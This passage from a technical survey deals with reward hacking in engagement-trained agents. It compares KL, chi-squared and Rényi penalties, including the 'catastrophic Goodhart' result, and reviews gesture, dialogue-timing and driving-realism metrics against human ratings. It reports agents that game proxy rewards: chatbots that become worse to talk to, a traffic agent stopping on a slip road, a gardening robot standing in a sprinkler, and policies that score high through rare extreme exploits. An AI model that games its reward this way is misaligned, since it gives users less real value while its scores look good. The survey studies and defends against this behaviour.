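| Highest-value word among those the language model suggests | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with cautious value estimates | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
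| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

(Soft Q-learning replaces the highest Q-value in the training target with a smoother combination of all of them, which reduces overestimation.)

The penalty helped, as the two penalised chatbots scored significantly higher than the other reward-trained ones. Making the value estimates more cautious without a penalty raised the total score by less than a point. But people rated the language model with no reward training higher still, even though the penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions. If the ratings represent the real aim, this is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

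The result was similar with a stronger language model. In the ratings first published in 2019, plain Q-learning totalled 11.91 and the best penalised chatbot 14.67. The 2020 paper adds that the language model they started from scored 18.59.

The language model and the penalised chatbots differed most in their ratings for diversity. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so few recordings, the agents settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. KL(agent, reference) does little to prevent this, since an agent that drops half of what the language model would say, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, has a KL of only ln 2, or 0.69. Rewarding a chatbot only for not repeating itself raised the total to 15.48, the best result from eight single rewards. That total is too close to 16.03 to tell apart, because each has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

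The 2019 study also tested a penalised chatbot whose only reward was for prolonging conversations. Its total rating was 13.57, which put conversation length fifth when the eight rewards tried were ranked by rating.

In these experiments, the researchers also chatted with the agents to choose the reward weights and decide when to stop training. With the penalty as the only safeguard, the agents might have turned out worse.

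### Large rewards at almost no cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward error is heavy-tailed. They treat the proxy reward as the real value plus an error. If the error has a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a very large error falls at least roughly exponentially as its size increases. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are rare but more likely than with a light tail.

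They prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the reference policy, however small, there is a policy that reaches that reward within that divergence.

The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and a number c. The policy behaves like the reference, except that it gets a reward above t with probability c ÷ t, and everything else becomes slightly less likely to make room. Each of those rewards exceeds t, so together they add more than (c ÷ t) × t = c to the average. The KL is roughly

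(c ÷ t) × ln[(c ÷ t) ÷ (reference's probability of a reward above t)]

Raising t makes the first factor smaller. It also makes the logarithm larger, because the reference reaches such rewards less often. With a heavy tail, however, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks towards zero while the extra reward stays above c.

In the table below, c is 10. The reference's probability of a reward above t is 1 ÷ t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

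| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the KL stays near 10 however extreme the rewards become, so the agent cannot get the reward while keeping the KL low. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, any limit on the KL also limits the average reward.

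The same limit applies to the real value if it is light-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy 99.999 per cent of the time, so it can hardly be much better for users, yet its proxy reward would be far higher. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for optimisation that ends with no more real value than the reference policy had.

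The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL. They expect more trouble when developers hold the KL at a target, because the agent can then raise its reward by making the rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary behaviour gets worse.

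If the error is light-tailed and independent of the real value, and the real value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise the real value to any level. But independence is a demanding condition, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad replies but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling replies with large positive errors, because large errors are much more common than exceptional quality. Choosing replies with ever higher scores eventually works no better than choosing at random.

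Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

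This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward doesn't quite prove that the error is light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising a reward model for too long lowers real quality, even with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, that decline must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect it happens because errors and quality are related.

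The theorem can't apply to the laughing robot's proxy reward, because the number of connection events in 15 seconds is limited. Time spent talking to a chatbot has no such limit, and a few users who talk for whole days could give it a heavy tail. A designer can keep the theorem from applying by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can also do damage, since a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. Capping the reward for conversation length seems less risky, because few designers have a good reason to want a tenth hour of conversation.

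### Penalising the situations an agent brings about

Laidlaw and colleagues propose changing the penalty to compare occupancy measures (the share of time spent in each combination of situation and action) instead of the actions chosen in each situation. They also propose using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence.

The laughing robot illustrates the first change. Suppose a person who is already laughing carries on at each 25-millisecond step with a probability of 37 in 38, which makes the average laugh 38 steps long, or 0.95 seconds. The robot is just as likely as the person to start laughing at any step when it isn't already, but it carries on with a probability of 999 in 1,000. The KL between their choices at each step of a laugh is only 0.022, yet the robot's average laugh lasts 25 seconds, and it spends 29 per cent of its time laughing, compared with 1.5 per cent for the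 person. Averaged over all steps, the KL between actions is about 0.006, while the KL between the shares of time spent laughing is about 0.61.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated insulin pump. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step looked similar action by action, but left the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They also proved that no penalty on actions alone can rule this out in general. For any divergence in the large family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any way of scaling it, there is a task in which a policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but does worse on the real aim.

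For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They differ once training covers whole conversations, as it has to if the reward is for keeping a user talking.

The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = sum of (a − h)² ÷ h

where a and h are now the agent's and the reference's shares of time. KL grows with the logarithm of a ÷ h, and chi-squared grows with the ratio itself, so it penalises rare extremes much more. In the heavy-tailed construction above, the KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the threshold rises from 1,000 to a million, whereas chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. It also limits the damage from a large error. With a chi-squared penalty and a weight of 0.5, the robot that can laugh or stay quiet would laugh 3 per cent of the time if laughing earned 1, and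 16 per cent if its network mistook that reward for 10. With the KL penalty, the same mistake made it laugh practically all the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the real reward improves:

G ÷ σ ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [G′ ÷ σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The terms are:

- G, the agent's average real reward minus the reference policy's
- G′, the same difference in the proxy reward
- σ and σ′, the standard deviations of the real and proxy rewards while the reference policy is acting
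- r, the correlation between the two rewards while the reference policy is acting, which must be positive
- χ², the chi-squared divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the reference policy's

If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the part of the proxy reward that the real reward doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the reference policy. Changing behaviour by a given χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the unexplained part can account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the gain in the proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the real reward.

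Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. The unexplained part can contribute at most 0.6 to the proxy gain, so if the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the real reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If the agent moves further from human behaviour, to a χ² of 4, the unexplained part can contribute up to 1.2, so even a proxy gain of 1.1 doesn't guarantee that the real reward has risen.

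A weaker proxy makes the guarantee harder to obtain. The largest possible proxy gain for a given χ² is √χ², and the guarantee is positive only if the actual gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times that maximum. The threshold is 60 per cent of the maximum when r is 0.8, and 95 per cent when r is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the guarantee never rises above zero. An agent that maximised the guarantee there would do no better than copy the reference policy. The theorem also requires that the agent never do anything the reference policy never does. If the actors were the reference, a laugh of 198 seconds would break this condition and make χ² infinite.

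In practice, nobody can calculate the divergence between occupancy measures directly for a complicated task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates ln(a ÷ h) for each situation and action, and the agent loses reward according to that estimate. They alternate between improving the discriminator and improving the agent.

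They tried this on four simulated tasks and compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a chatbot. In the traffic task, the proxy reward was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to stop on the slip road so that cars on the motorway could go faster. The proxy reward in the pandemic task left out political cost, as in Pan and colleagues' study, and the one in the insulin task prioritised the cost of insulin. In the gardening game, a robot got credit for standing in a sprinkler because all the tomatoes appeared to be watered from there. The chatbot was trained with a small reward model, and a larger one represented the real aim. The figures are real rewards, so higher is better.

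| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Gardening game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

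Training without a penalty always produced a policy far worse than the reference policy. Both penalties prevented this, but they differed in how much improvement they allowed. In the insulin task, training with the occupancy penalty achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the real reward, while training with the penalty on actions achieved none. In the pandemic task, training with the occupancy penalty achieved only about 11 per cent.

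The advantage of chi-squared itself is less clear. For the chatbot, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is within the variation between training runs. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the share of time spent in each situation, ignoring actions. In the traffic task, a chi-squared penalty of that kind scored −2.18, hardly better than the reference.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for each penalty at its best weight, which they could identify because they knew the real reward. A designer with only a proxy reward could not choose the weight that way. The theory suggests a weight of σ′ × √(1 − r²), but calculating r also requires knowing the real reward, at least for a sample of ordinary behaviour. The occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, so their weight can be chosen less precisely.

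A few outliers can make training unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues limit the penalty on any one step and discard the most extreme 1 per cent at each end when they estimate the χ² divergence. These measures are sensible, but they weaken the method's response to very rare unnatural behaviour, which χ² is supposed to punish.

### Other penalties from 2026

Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family of divergences that are each identified by a number called the order. KL has order 1, and the divergence of order 2 is a form of chi-squared (the logarithm of 1 + χ²). The paper proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, where limiting KL does not.

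They then trained a small language model using a small reward model and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. The original rewards were roughly light-tailed, so they made them heavy-tailed by raising each one to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger model rose at first and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores from the stronger model typically rose and levelled off.

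Zhang and colleagues got similar results in a second experiment, in which an agent searched for nonsensical strings that a reward model scored highly. There the heavy tail came from flaws in the reward model. However, both experiments used the same weight for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL, so the same weight makes the penalty stricter, which may explain some of the benefit. Also, the judge in both experiments was another network rather than a person.

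A designer can instead lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, represent each reward as a range of possible values with probabilities. They show that a cautious agent with a KL penalty of weight β should use the single value

−β × ln(average of e^(−reward ÷ β))

Suppose a long laugh is equally likely to be worth 2 or 12, and a short laugh 9.5 or 11.5. With a β of 1, the long laugh counts as 2.7 instead of its average of 7, and the short laugh as 10.1 instead of 10.5. The formula approaches the plain average as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks. The formula helps only if the reward model's output reflects its uncertainty. If the model predicts with high confidence that users enjoy three minutes of laughter, the formula would not correct that prediction.

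Some researchers doubt that the KL penalty is needed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces it with a penalty on steep gradients, which steers training away from solutions where a tiny change in the network would sharply change the result. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in most of the paper's comparisons, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty whose reference policy is periodically updated did slightly better.

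*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one by Hu and colleagues in 2025 that improved reasoning. Those runs used rule-based rewards, which can, for example, mark a mathematical answer right or wrong. Engagement has no comparable rule, so their success is little evidence of whether a chatbot trained on users' reactions could do without a penalty. The paper's more general objection also applies to engagement. A KL penalty limits how far an agent can follow a bad proxy reward, but the agent still follows it, so correcting the reward is the better remedy.

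### Testing with the divergence used in training

When a designer trains an agent to keep a measure of divergence from human behaviour low, a low score on that measure is weak evidence that the agent behaves naturally. The score mostly reflects the weight the designer gave the penalty. A high score would still be informative, because it would mean the agent had departed from human behaviour despite the penalty.

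The agent can also change anything the penalty doesn't measure. Suppose a designer penalises a robot only for differing from the actors in the share of time it spends laughing. The robot could match their 1.5 per cent exactly with one 198-second laugh every 3 hours and 40 minutes. Measuring the share of time again after training would not detect this, but measuring the longest laugh would. Even the behaviour that the penalty does measure can include rare oddities. An agent with a KL of 0.1 from its reference can spend about 1.2 per cent of its time on something the reference does one time in a million.

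Using the same reference data for training and testing is another weakness. If the recordings contain only actors in emotional scenes, the penalty trains the agent to behave like them, and the agent then passes the test for doing so. Reusing a discriminator from training causes a similar problem, because the agent has learned to avoid whatever that network can detect. A more independent test would use recordings of other people and a statistic that played no part in training, and any discriminator would be trained from scratch.

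Even then, the comparison would measure only how human-like the agent is. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty kept the chatbots much closer to the language model throughout training than plain Q-learning did. Only ratings from people showed that the chatbots had become worse to talk to than the language model they started from.

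## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

A score for how far an agent's behaviour differs from people's is useful to a designer only if people would notice the difference. Such scores are routine for animated characters that gesture as they talk, for spoken-dialogue systems and for simulated traffic. A score may fail to match human judgement because it leaves out the features people notice, because it ignores the context of the behaviour, or because people prefer something other than average human behaviour.

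Few of these agents learned to maximise a reward, and none was trained to maximise engagement. Most learned to imitate recordings, and their usual faults are jerky or badly timed movements rather than three-minute laughs. Raters would probably notice the same things in a social robot. But a score's agreement with ratings of imitators is only weak evidence that it would agree with ratings of an agent trained on engagement, which may behave more strangely than any agent in the comparison.

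### The Fréchet gesture distance

A gesture generator takes recorded speech and produces movements for a 3D character. The best-known automatic score for its output is the Fréchet gesture distance, or FGD. A neural network first converts each stretch of movement into a list of numbers, called features. FGD then compares the average features of human movement with those of generated movement, and does the same for their covariances (how much each feature varies, and how the features vary together). In the notation of Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, slightly simplified,

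FGD = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for people, μ′ and Σ′ are those for the generator, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If laugh length were the only feature, Hussain and colleagues' published figures would give NFQ a score of 0.20² + 2.29² = 5.28 and batch-DQN a score of 0.19² + 0.10² = 0.046. NFQ's score would be more than 100 times batch-DQN's, whereas its symmetric KL was only one and a half times batch-DQN's. The squares make the formula much more sensitive than symmetric KL to rare extremes such as the 198-second laugh.

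However, the formula uses only means and covariances. If half of a robot's laughs lasted 0.06 seconds and the other half 1.84 seconds, their mean and standard deviation would match the actors' exactly, and the robot would score zero.

In practice the features come from a network, so the score depends on what that network has learned to represent. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) criticises researchers for often training their own network without checking whether its features matter to viewers. It adds that FGD values from different papers aren't comparable if, for example, the sample sizes differ.

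The best-known tests of FGD come from the GENEA challenges, in which teams train gesture generators on the same recordings and paid raters judge the results. In the 2022 challenge, conventional automatic scores did not correlate well with rated human-likeness, except for FGD, which had a Kendall's tau of about −0.5. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Since a lower FGD is better, −0.5 means that FGD and the raters agreed on about three pairs in four, compared with two in four by chance.

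That is enough to make FGD useful for spotting a poor system, but not for choosing between two good ones. *DuoGesture* (2026) treats FGD as the measure most consistently linked to perceived human-likeness. Removing information about emotion from the paper's model raised FGD from 4.081 to 4.110. With a correlation of this strength, we can't assume that a viewer would see any difference.

In a broader test, Milkin and colleagues retrained four generators on the same data and used each to animate the same 15 ten-second stretches of speech, which gave 60 clips. One group of 49 people watched the clips in silence and rated human-likeness, diversity of motion and freedom from animation errors. Another group of 52 watched with sound and rated how well the gestures fitted the timing and content of the speech.

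| Generator | FGD | Raters' usual ranking, silent | Raters' ranking, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemConFlow | 2.245 | 1st | 1st |
| SemTalk | 4.266 | 2nd | 3rd |
| GestureLSM | 4.268 | 4th | 4th |
| EMAGE | 5.523 | 3rd | 2nd |

The system with the best FGD is also the one raters ranked first. However, EMAGE came second for fit to the speech even though it has the worst FGD. SemTalk and GestureLSM have practically the same FGD, but raters clearly preferred SemTalk.

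Milkin and colleagues also compared 13 automatic scores with the ratings clip by clip, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. None tracked all five ratings. Coverage, the share of recorded movements with at least one generated movement close by, had the strongest correlation with speech timing, at 0.73, and FGD's was similar. For human-likeness, the best score, a measure of smoothness, reached only 0.61 in absolute value, so FGD's correlation can have been no stronger.

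These correlations are less certain than 60 clips would suggest, because the clips come from only four generators. GestureLSM's coverage was about a seventh of the others', and raters ranked it last for fit to the speech, so this one generator may account for much of the 0.73 correlation. SemConFlow, the raters' favourite, ranked third of the four on coverage.

Two of the scores measure plausible features but did not agree with the human ratings. Beat consistency, which measures how closely peaks of movement coincide with beats in the speech, correlated negatively with all five ratings, perhaps because a character that moves on every beat looks mechanical. The other score used a trained network to compare the meaning of the gestures with the meaning of the words. It had no significant correlation with any rating, including the rating of how well the gestures fit the content.

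Combining the scores helped a little. Milkin and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of 13 scores to each rating, leaving out one clip at a time and testing the sum on that clip. The correlations were 0.01 to 0.08 higher than those of the best single score, and the highest was 0.78, for fit to the content. This was an easy test, because the fitting still used 14 other clips from the same generator as the one left out.

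### Real gestures with the wrong speech

Coverage and FGD are among the best predictors of how well gestures fit the speech, even though neither takes the speech into account. This may be because people find it hard to judge fit separately from quality. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss et al., 2025) describes this problem in the first GENEA challenge, held in 2020. Raters gave good-looking motion fairly high marks for fit even when it did not depend on the speech. Their ratings for fit and realism had a correlation of over 0.5, although the organisers had told them to ignore human-likeness when judging fit.

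Later challenges solved this by showing raters two clips from the same source, one with its own speech and one with speech from elsewhere, and asking in which clip the movements matched the speech better. A generator that ignores the speech will score about 50 per cent, however good its movements look.

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to 12 entries, two baseline systems and recordings of real people. For the real people, raters picked the matching clip 73.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The mismatched clips paired the same human movements with different stretches of speech, with some trimming to fit. As with laughs moved to random moments, a pooled score would be almost identical for the two sets, yet raters often noticed the difference, subtle as it was.

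The generators did much worse on this test than on human-likeness. In silent clips rated from 0 to 100, the median rating was 71 for real people and 69 for the best entry. With sound, the same entry scored 61.8 per cent, and the other systems scored between 49 and 58 per cent.

A further test is the closest to the laughing robot's situation, because it dealt with listening. Kucherenko and colleagues chose 29 moments at which the person listening had visibly responded to the speaker, for example by nodding. They generated the listener's movements twice, once from the speaker shown in the clip and once from a different speaker, and 423 raters chose the version that suited the conversation better. For real listeners, they chose correctly 67.9 per cent of the time. No generator exceeded 53.5 per cent, and the entry with the near-human rating of 69 scored 46.7 per cent, slightly but significantly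 worse than chance. (The comparison flatters the real listeners a little, because their mismatched movements came from a different conversation altogether and so didn't fit their own speech either.)

Nagy and colleagues kept the movements the same in both clips and swapped only the sound. They tested six published generators with more than 600 raters and 16,000 votes. They report realism, judged without sound, as an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

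| Source of motion | Realism (Elo rating) | Matching speech chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people | 1133 | 74% |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | about 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | about 50% |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 57% |
| AMUSE | 824 | about 50% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 60% |

ConvoFusion's rating implies that viewers would find it more lifelike than a real person in 46 per cent of comparisons, yet its gestures fitted random speech just as well as the speech they were meant to accompany. DiffuseStyleGesture was the least realistic but tied for the best fit between gestures and speech. Judging only how the movements looked would have ranked these two in the wrong order for any purpose that depends on responding to what someone says.

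Nagy and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that movements that would suit any speech also score 50 per cent, even if nobody would object to them. A listener's occasional slow nod might suit any speech, but a laugh is much less likely to, since one that suits a joke rarely suits bad news.

Human ratings also vary from study to study, so a score can't be expected to agree with all of them. In its original study, DiffuseStyleGesture averaged about 4.1 out of 5, against 4.2 for real people. Its Elo rating in the later study corresponds to beating real people in only 8 per cent of comparisons. Retraining it on new data may account for part of the drop. But Nagy and colleagues also found that none of the 26 recent publications they reviewed had controlled for the effect of realism on judgements of fit.

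### Timing in spoken dialogue

Full-duplex spoken-dialogue models can listen and talk at the same time, so they can interrupt, talk over the other speaker and give backchannels as people do. Researchers compare them with people by detecting when each speaker is talking and counting events. *DuplexChat* (2026) lists typical statistics: how often the speakers exchange turns, how long turns last, how many backchannels occur per minute, and how much of the time both speakers talk at once.

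Full-Duplex-Bench is a set of tests that many of these models now take. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the first version, which covers four situations:

- the user pauses in the middle of a turn, and the model should wait
- the user talks at length, and the model should give backchannels without taking over
- the user finishes, and the model should reply
- the user interrupts the model, and the model should respond to what they said

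For most of these, the main measure is the share of samples in which the model takes the turn. For backchannels, the benchmark also measures how often the model produces them and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's timing and people's. Only 55 samples test backchannels, so small differences in the divergence could easily be due to chance.

Whether backchannel statistics reveal an unnaturally long laugh depends on how a backchannel is defined. In *DuplexChat*, which adapts the Full-Duplex-Bench analysis, a burst of speech counts as a backchannel if it is shorter than a second, contains few words and falls within the other person's turn. Anything that lasts a second or more is a turn. If the software treats laughter as speech, a 198-second laugh would be a very long turn and would not affect the backchannel statistics. The average human laugh in Hussain and colleagues' recordings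 lasted 0.95 seconds, so many ordinary laughs would also be turns. A designer would find the long laugh only by looking at turn length, overlap or how often the model takes over. *TurnBench* (2026) objects that each existing benchmark has its own definition of backchannels and interruptions, with no basis in research on how conversation works.

The choice of reference data also affects the scores. In samples of about 700 English and 900 Japanese dialogues, *DuplexChat* found more frequent backchannels, more exchanges of turns and more simultaneous speech in the Japanese ones. A listener who is ordinary in Japanese conversation could therefore look overactive when compared with English recordings.

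Most of these statistics leave out what the speakers are talking about. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) criticises timing statistics pooled over a whole collection of recordings for this reason. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing each of the model's delays with the human delay at the same point in the same conversation. Suppose a person answers an easy question after 0.2 seconds and a hard one after 1 second. A model that takes 1 second on the easy question and 0.2 seconds on the hard one would have the same pooled distribution as the person, but an average error of 0.8 seconds. This method can be too strict, because a different person might also have paused longer before the easy question.

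Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *TurnNat*, compared a score for timing with listeners' judgements. They trained a network on about 250 hours of natural conversation to predict when each speaker's voice would be active over the next two seconds. Their score, also called TurnNat, is based on how improbable the actual voice activity was under the network's predictions. It uses only the two seconds before each start or finish of an utterance, and gives equal weight to the average improbability of these moments and the average for the most improbable quarter of them.

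To test TurnNat, Zhang and colleagues took clips of 20 to 25 seconds from real conversations and spoiled the timing in one of five ways. They delayed a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds, started it too early, removed it, inserted a turn where the speaker would have continued, or added two or three backchannels. The added backchannels were real ones from the same person and conversation, so only their number and position were wrong. Three listeners compared the natural and spoiled versions in each of 150 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that these judgements validated the test, and that TurnNat distinguished natural clips from spoiled ones across different kinds of failure.

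This is encouraging for detecting an overactive listener, because producing too many backchannels is close to what the laughing robot did. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately made changes well outside the normal human range, so the test shows agreement only about obvious faults. They also cite earlier work by Roddy and Harte, which found that how natural a delay seemed depended on the surrounding dialogue. Listeners can therefore disagree with any score that rates delays by length alone.

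Giving extra weight to the worst quarter makes TurnNat more sensitive to a single bad moment in a short clip. Suppose a clip has 20 starts and finishes, 19 with an improbability of 2 and one with 8. The one bad moment raises the plain average from 2 to 2.3 and the average of the worst five from 2 to 3.2, so the combined figure rises from 2 to 2.75. In a conversation with 2,000 starts and finishes, the same moment would raise the combined figure by less than 0.01.

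Another gap is that a 198-second laugh has only one start and one finish, so about 194 of those seconds have no effect on the score if the user stays silent. Each attempt by the user to speak adds a start and a finish to score, and the robot's continuous laughter would probably be rated unlikely at those points.

Timing statistics and human ratings also agreed in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, by Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026). They added a small network to two dialogue models to predict when a backchannel should begin, and made the model produce one whenever the probability passed an adjustable threshold. The backchannels became more frequent and better timed, and raters judged them on a par with real ones. More backchannels were an improvement here because the models had been giving too few, whereas the same change would have made the laughing robot worse.

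### Simulated drivers

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Their score measures how probable real behaviour is under the simulations. It combines nine statistics in three groups: movement, such as speed and acceleration; interaction with other road users; and position relative to the map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the interaction group can reveal cars that leave unnaturally large gaps as well as cars that follow too closely.

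*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares this score with how well the simulated cars drive, which is a different test from asking raters. Some of the cars learned by self-play, practising among copies of themselves for a reward. Of the agents in the three fields, these are the most similar to one trained on engagement.

| How the policy learned | Realism score |
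|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.68 |
| Self-play with regularisation | 0.725 |
| From 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |

The score does reflect the odd behaviour of the cars that learned from reward alone. Their speed, acceleration and distance from the nearest object were the least realistic, and regularisation improved every statistic. But the policy with the highest score collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks than the regularised self-play cars. Real drivers seldom crash, so its extra collisions were not humanlike.

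This result is less surprising given how the score is built. Collisions are only one of nine statistics, so more natural speeds and distances can make up for them. Like KL(people, agent), the score also barely penalises rare behaviour that people never show. It includes collisions, the feature that matters most to a passenger, but gives them too little weight. A designer might still reasonably choose the 0.755 policy to simulate realistic traffic, but should not use it to drive a car with passengers.

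Scoring simulated traffic against recordings can also penalise sensible behaviour. Montali and colleagues want simulated road users to respond to whatever a driverless car does, which a replayed recording can't do. But if a simulated car brakes where the real one didn't, and the car behind sensibly brakes too, neither matches the recording. Scoring 32 simulations of each scene reduces the problem, because some of them will stay close to what happened. The same problem arises when a robot listener responds well to a user but differently from the recorded listener.

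### When people prefer something else

In the 2022 GENEA challenge, raters found some generated gestures significantly more human-like than recordings of real people. Any score based on distance from those recordings would have ranked the recordings first. Faults in the recordings are at least as likely to explain the raters' judgement as a preference for something other than human behaviour. Kucherenko and colleagues note that motion capture can contain errors that make real movement look less than human, and that their virtual character had no mouth movements or gaze. Real people scored highest for human-likeness in the 2023 challenge and in the studies by Nagy and colleagues and by Milkin and colleagues.

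Milkin and colleagues' results for smoothness are better evidence of a preference. EMAGE's movements were almost exactly as smooth as real people's. SemConFlow's and SemTalk's were smoother, and raters generally found both more human-like than EMAGE. A score based on closeness to human smoothness would therefore have wrongly favoured EMAGE. Across the 60 clips, human-likeness ratings fell as movements became jerkier relative to the person's own. Real people still had the highest ratings, so the preference may be limited to generated movement, where a little extra smoothness could hide other faults.

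These raters were also answering questions about human-likeness, naturalness or fit, which encourage the use of human behaviour as the standard. People asked which listener they would rather talk to might well choose one who was more attentive or laughed less than average.

A designer can separate the three explanations by asking people to rate the reference data as well as the agent. For the laughing robot, raters could hear the actors' laughs in their original places, the same laughs moved to random moments, and the agent's laughs. If they preferred the actors' laughs in their original places to the moved ones, context matters. If they disliked the agent's laughs even when the lengths and timing matched the actors', some other feature must be wrong, such as loudness. If they preferred the agent's laughs to the actors', the actors are the wrong target or the recordings are poor.

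The clips would have to be longer than usual. Raters in the gesture studies watched about ten seconds at a time, and TurnNat's listeners heard 20 to 25 seconds. A clip of that length from the middle of a 198-second laugh would contain only laughter, and the rater could not tell that the laugh had already lasted a minute and a half.

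## Live tests: what people find comfortable

Raters who judge recorded gestures or dialogue are bystanders. Someone who meets a robot experiences its behaviour directly, and may be bothered by things a bystander would hardly notice. For example, an attentive look can become a stare if it lasts a second or two longer.

### How long a look should last

Binetti, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil dilation as an index of preferred mutual gaze duration*, tested 498 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 11 to 79 and from 56 countries. Each watched 40 clips of one actor, who looked straight at them for between 0.1 and 10.3 seconds. They imagined a silent encounter with a stranger on public transport, and pressed a key to show whether the look felt too short or too long to be comfortable. A program chose each new clip using the visitor's earlier answers, gradually finding the length they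 called too long half the time.

Among the 428 visitors with usable answers, the preferred length of a look averaged 3.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds between people. If preferences follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of people prefer between 1.9 and 4.7 seconds. Each person's judgements also varied by about 0.7 seconds. Combining the two spreads, we can estimate that a randomly chosen person has roughly a one in ten chance of calling a two-second look too long, rising to three in four at four seconds and 19 in 20 at five.

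However, the visitors had no key to press for "comfortable". The 3.3 seconds is therefore the point where "too short" and "too long" answers balance, and someone who preferred that length might also have been comfortable with two seconds or four.

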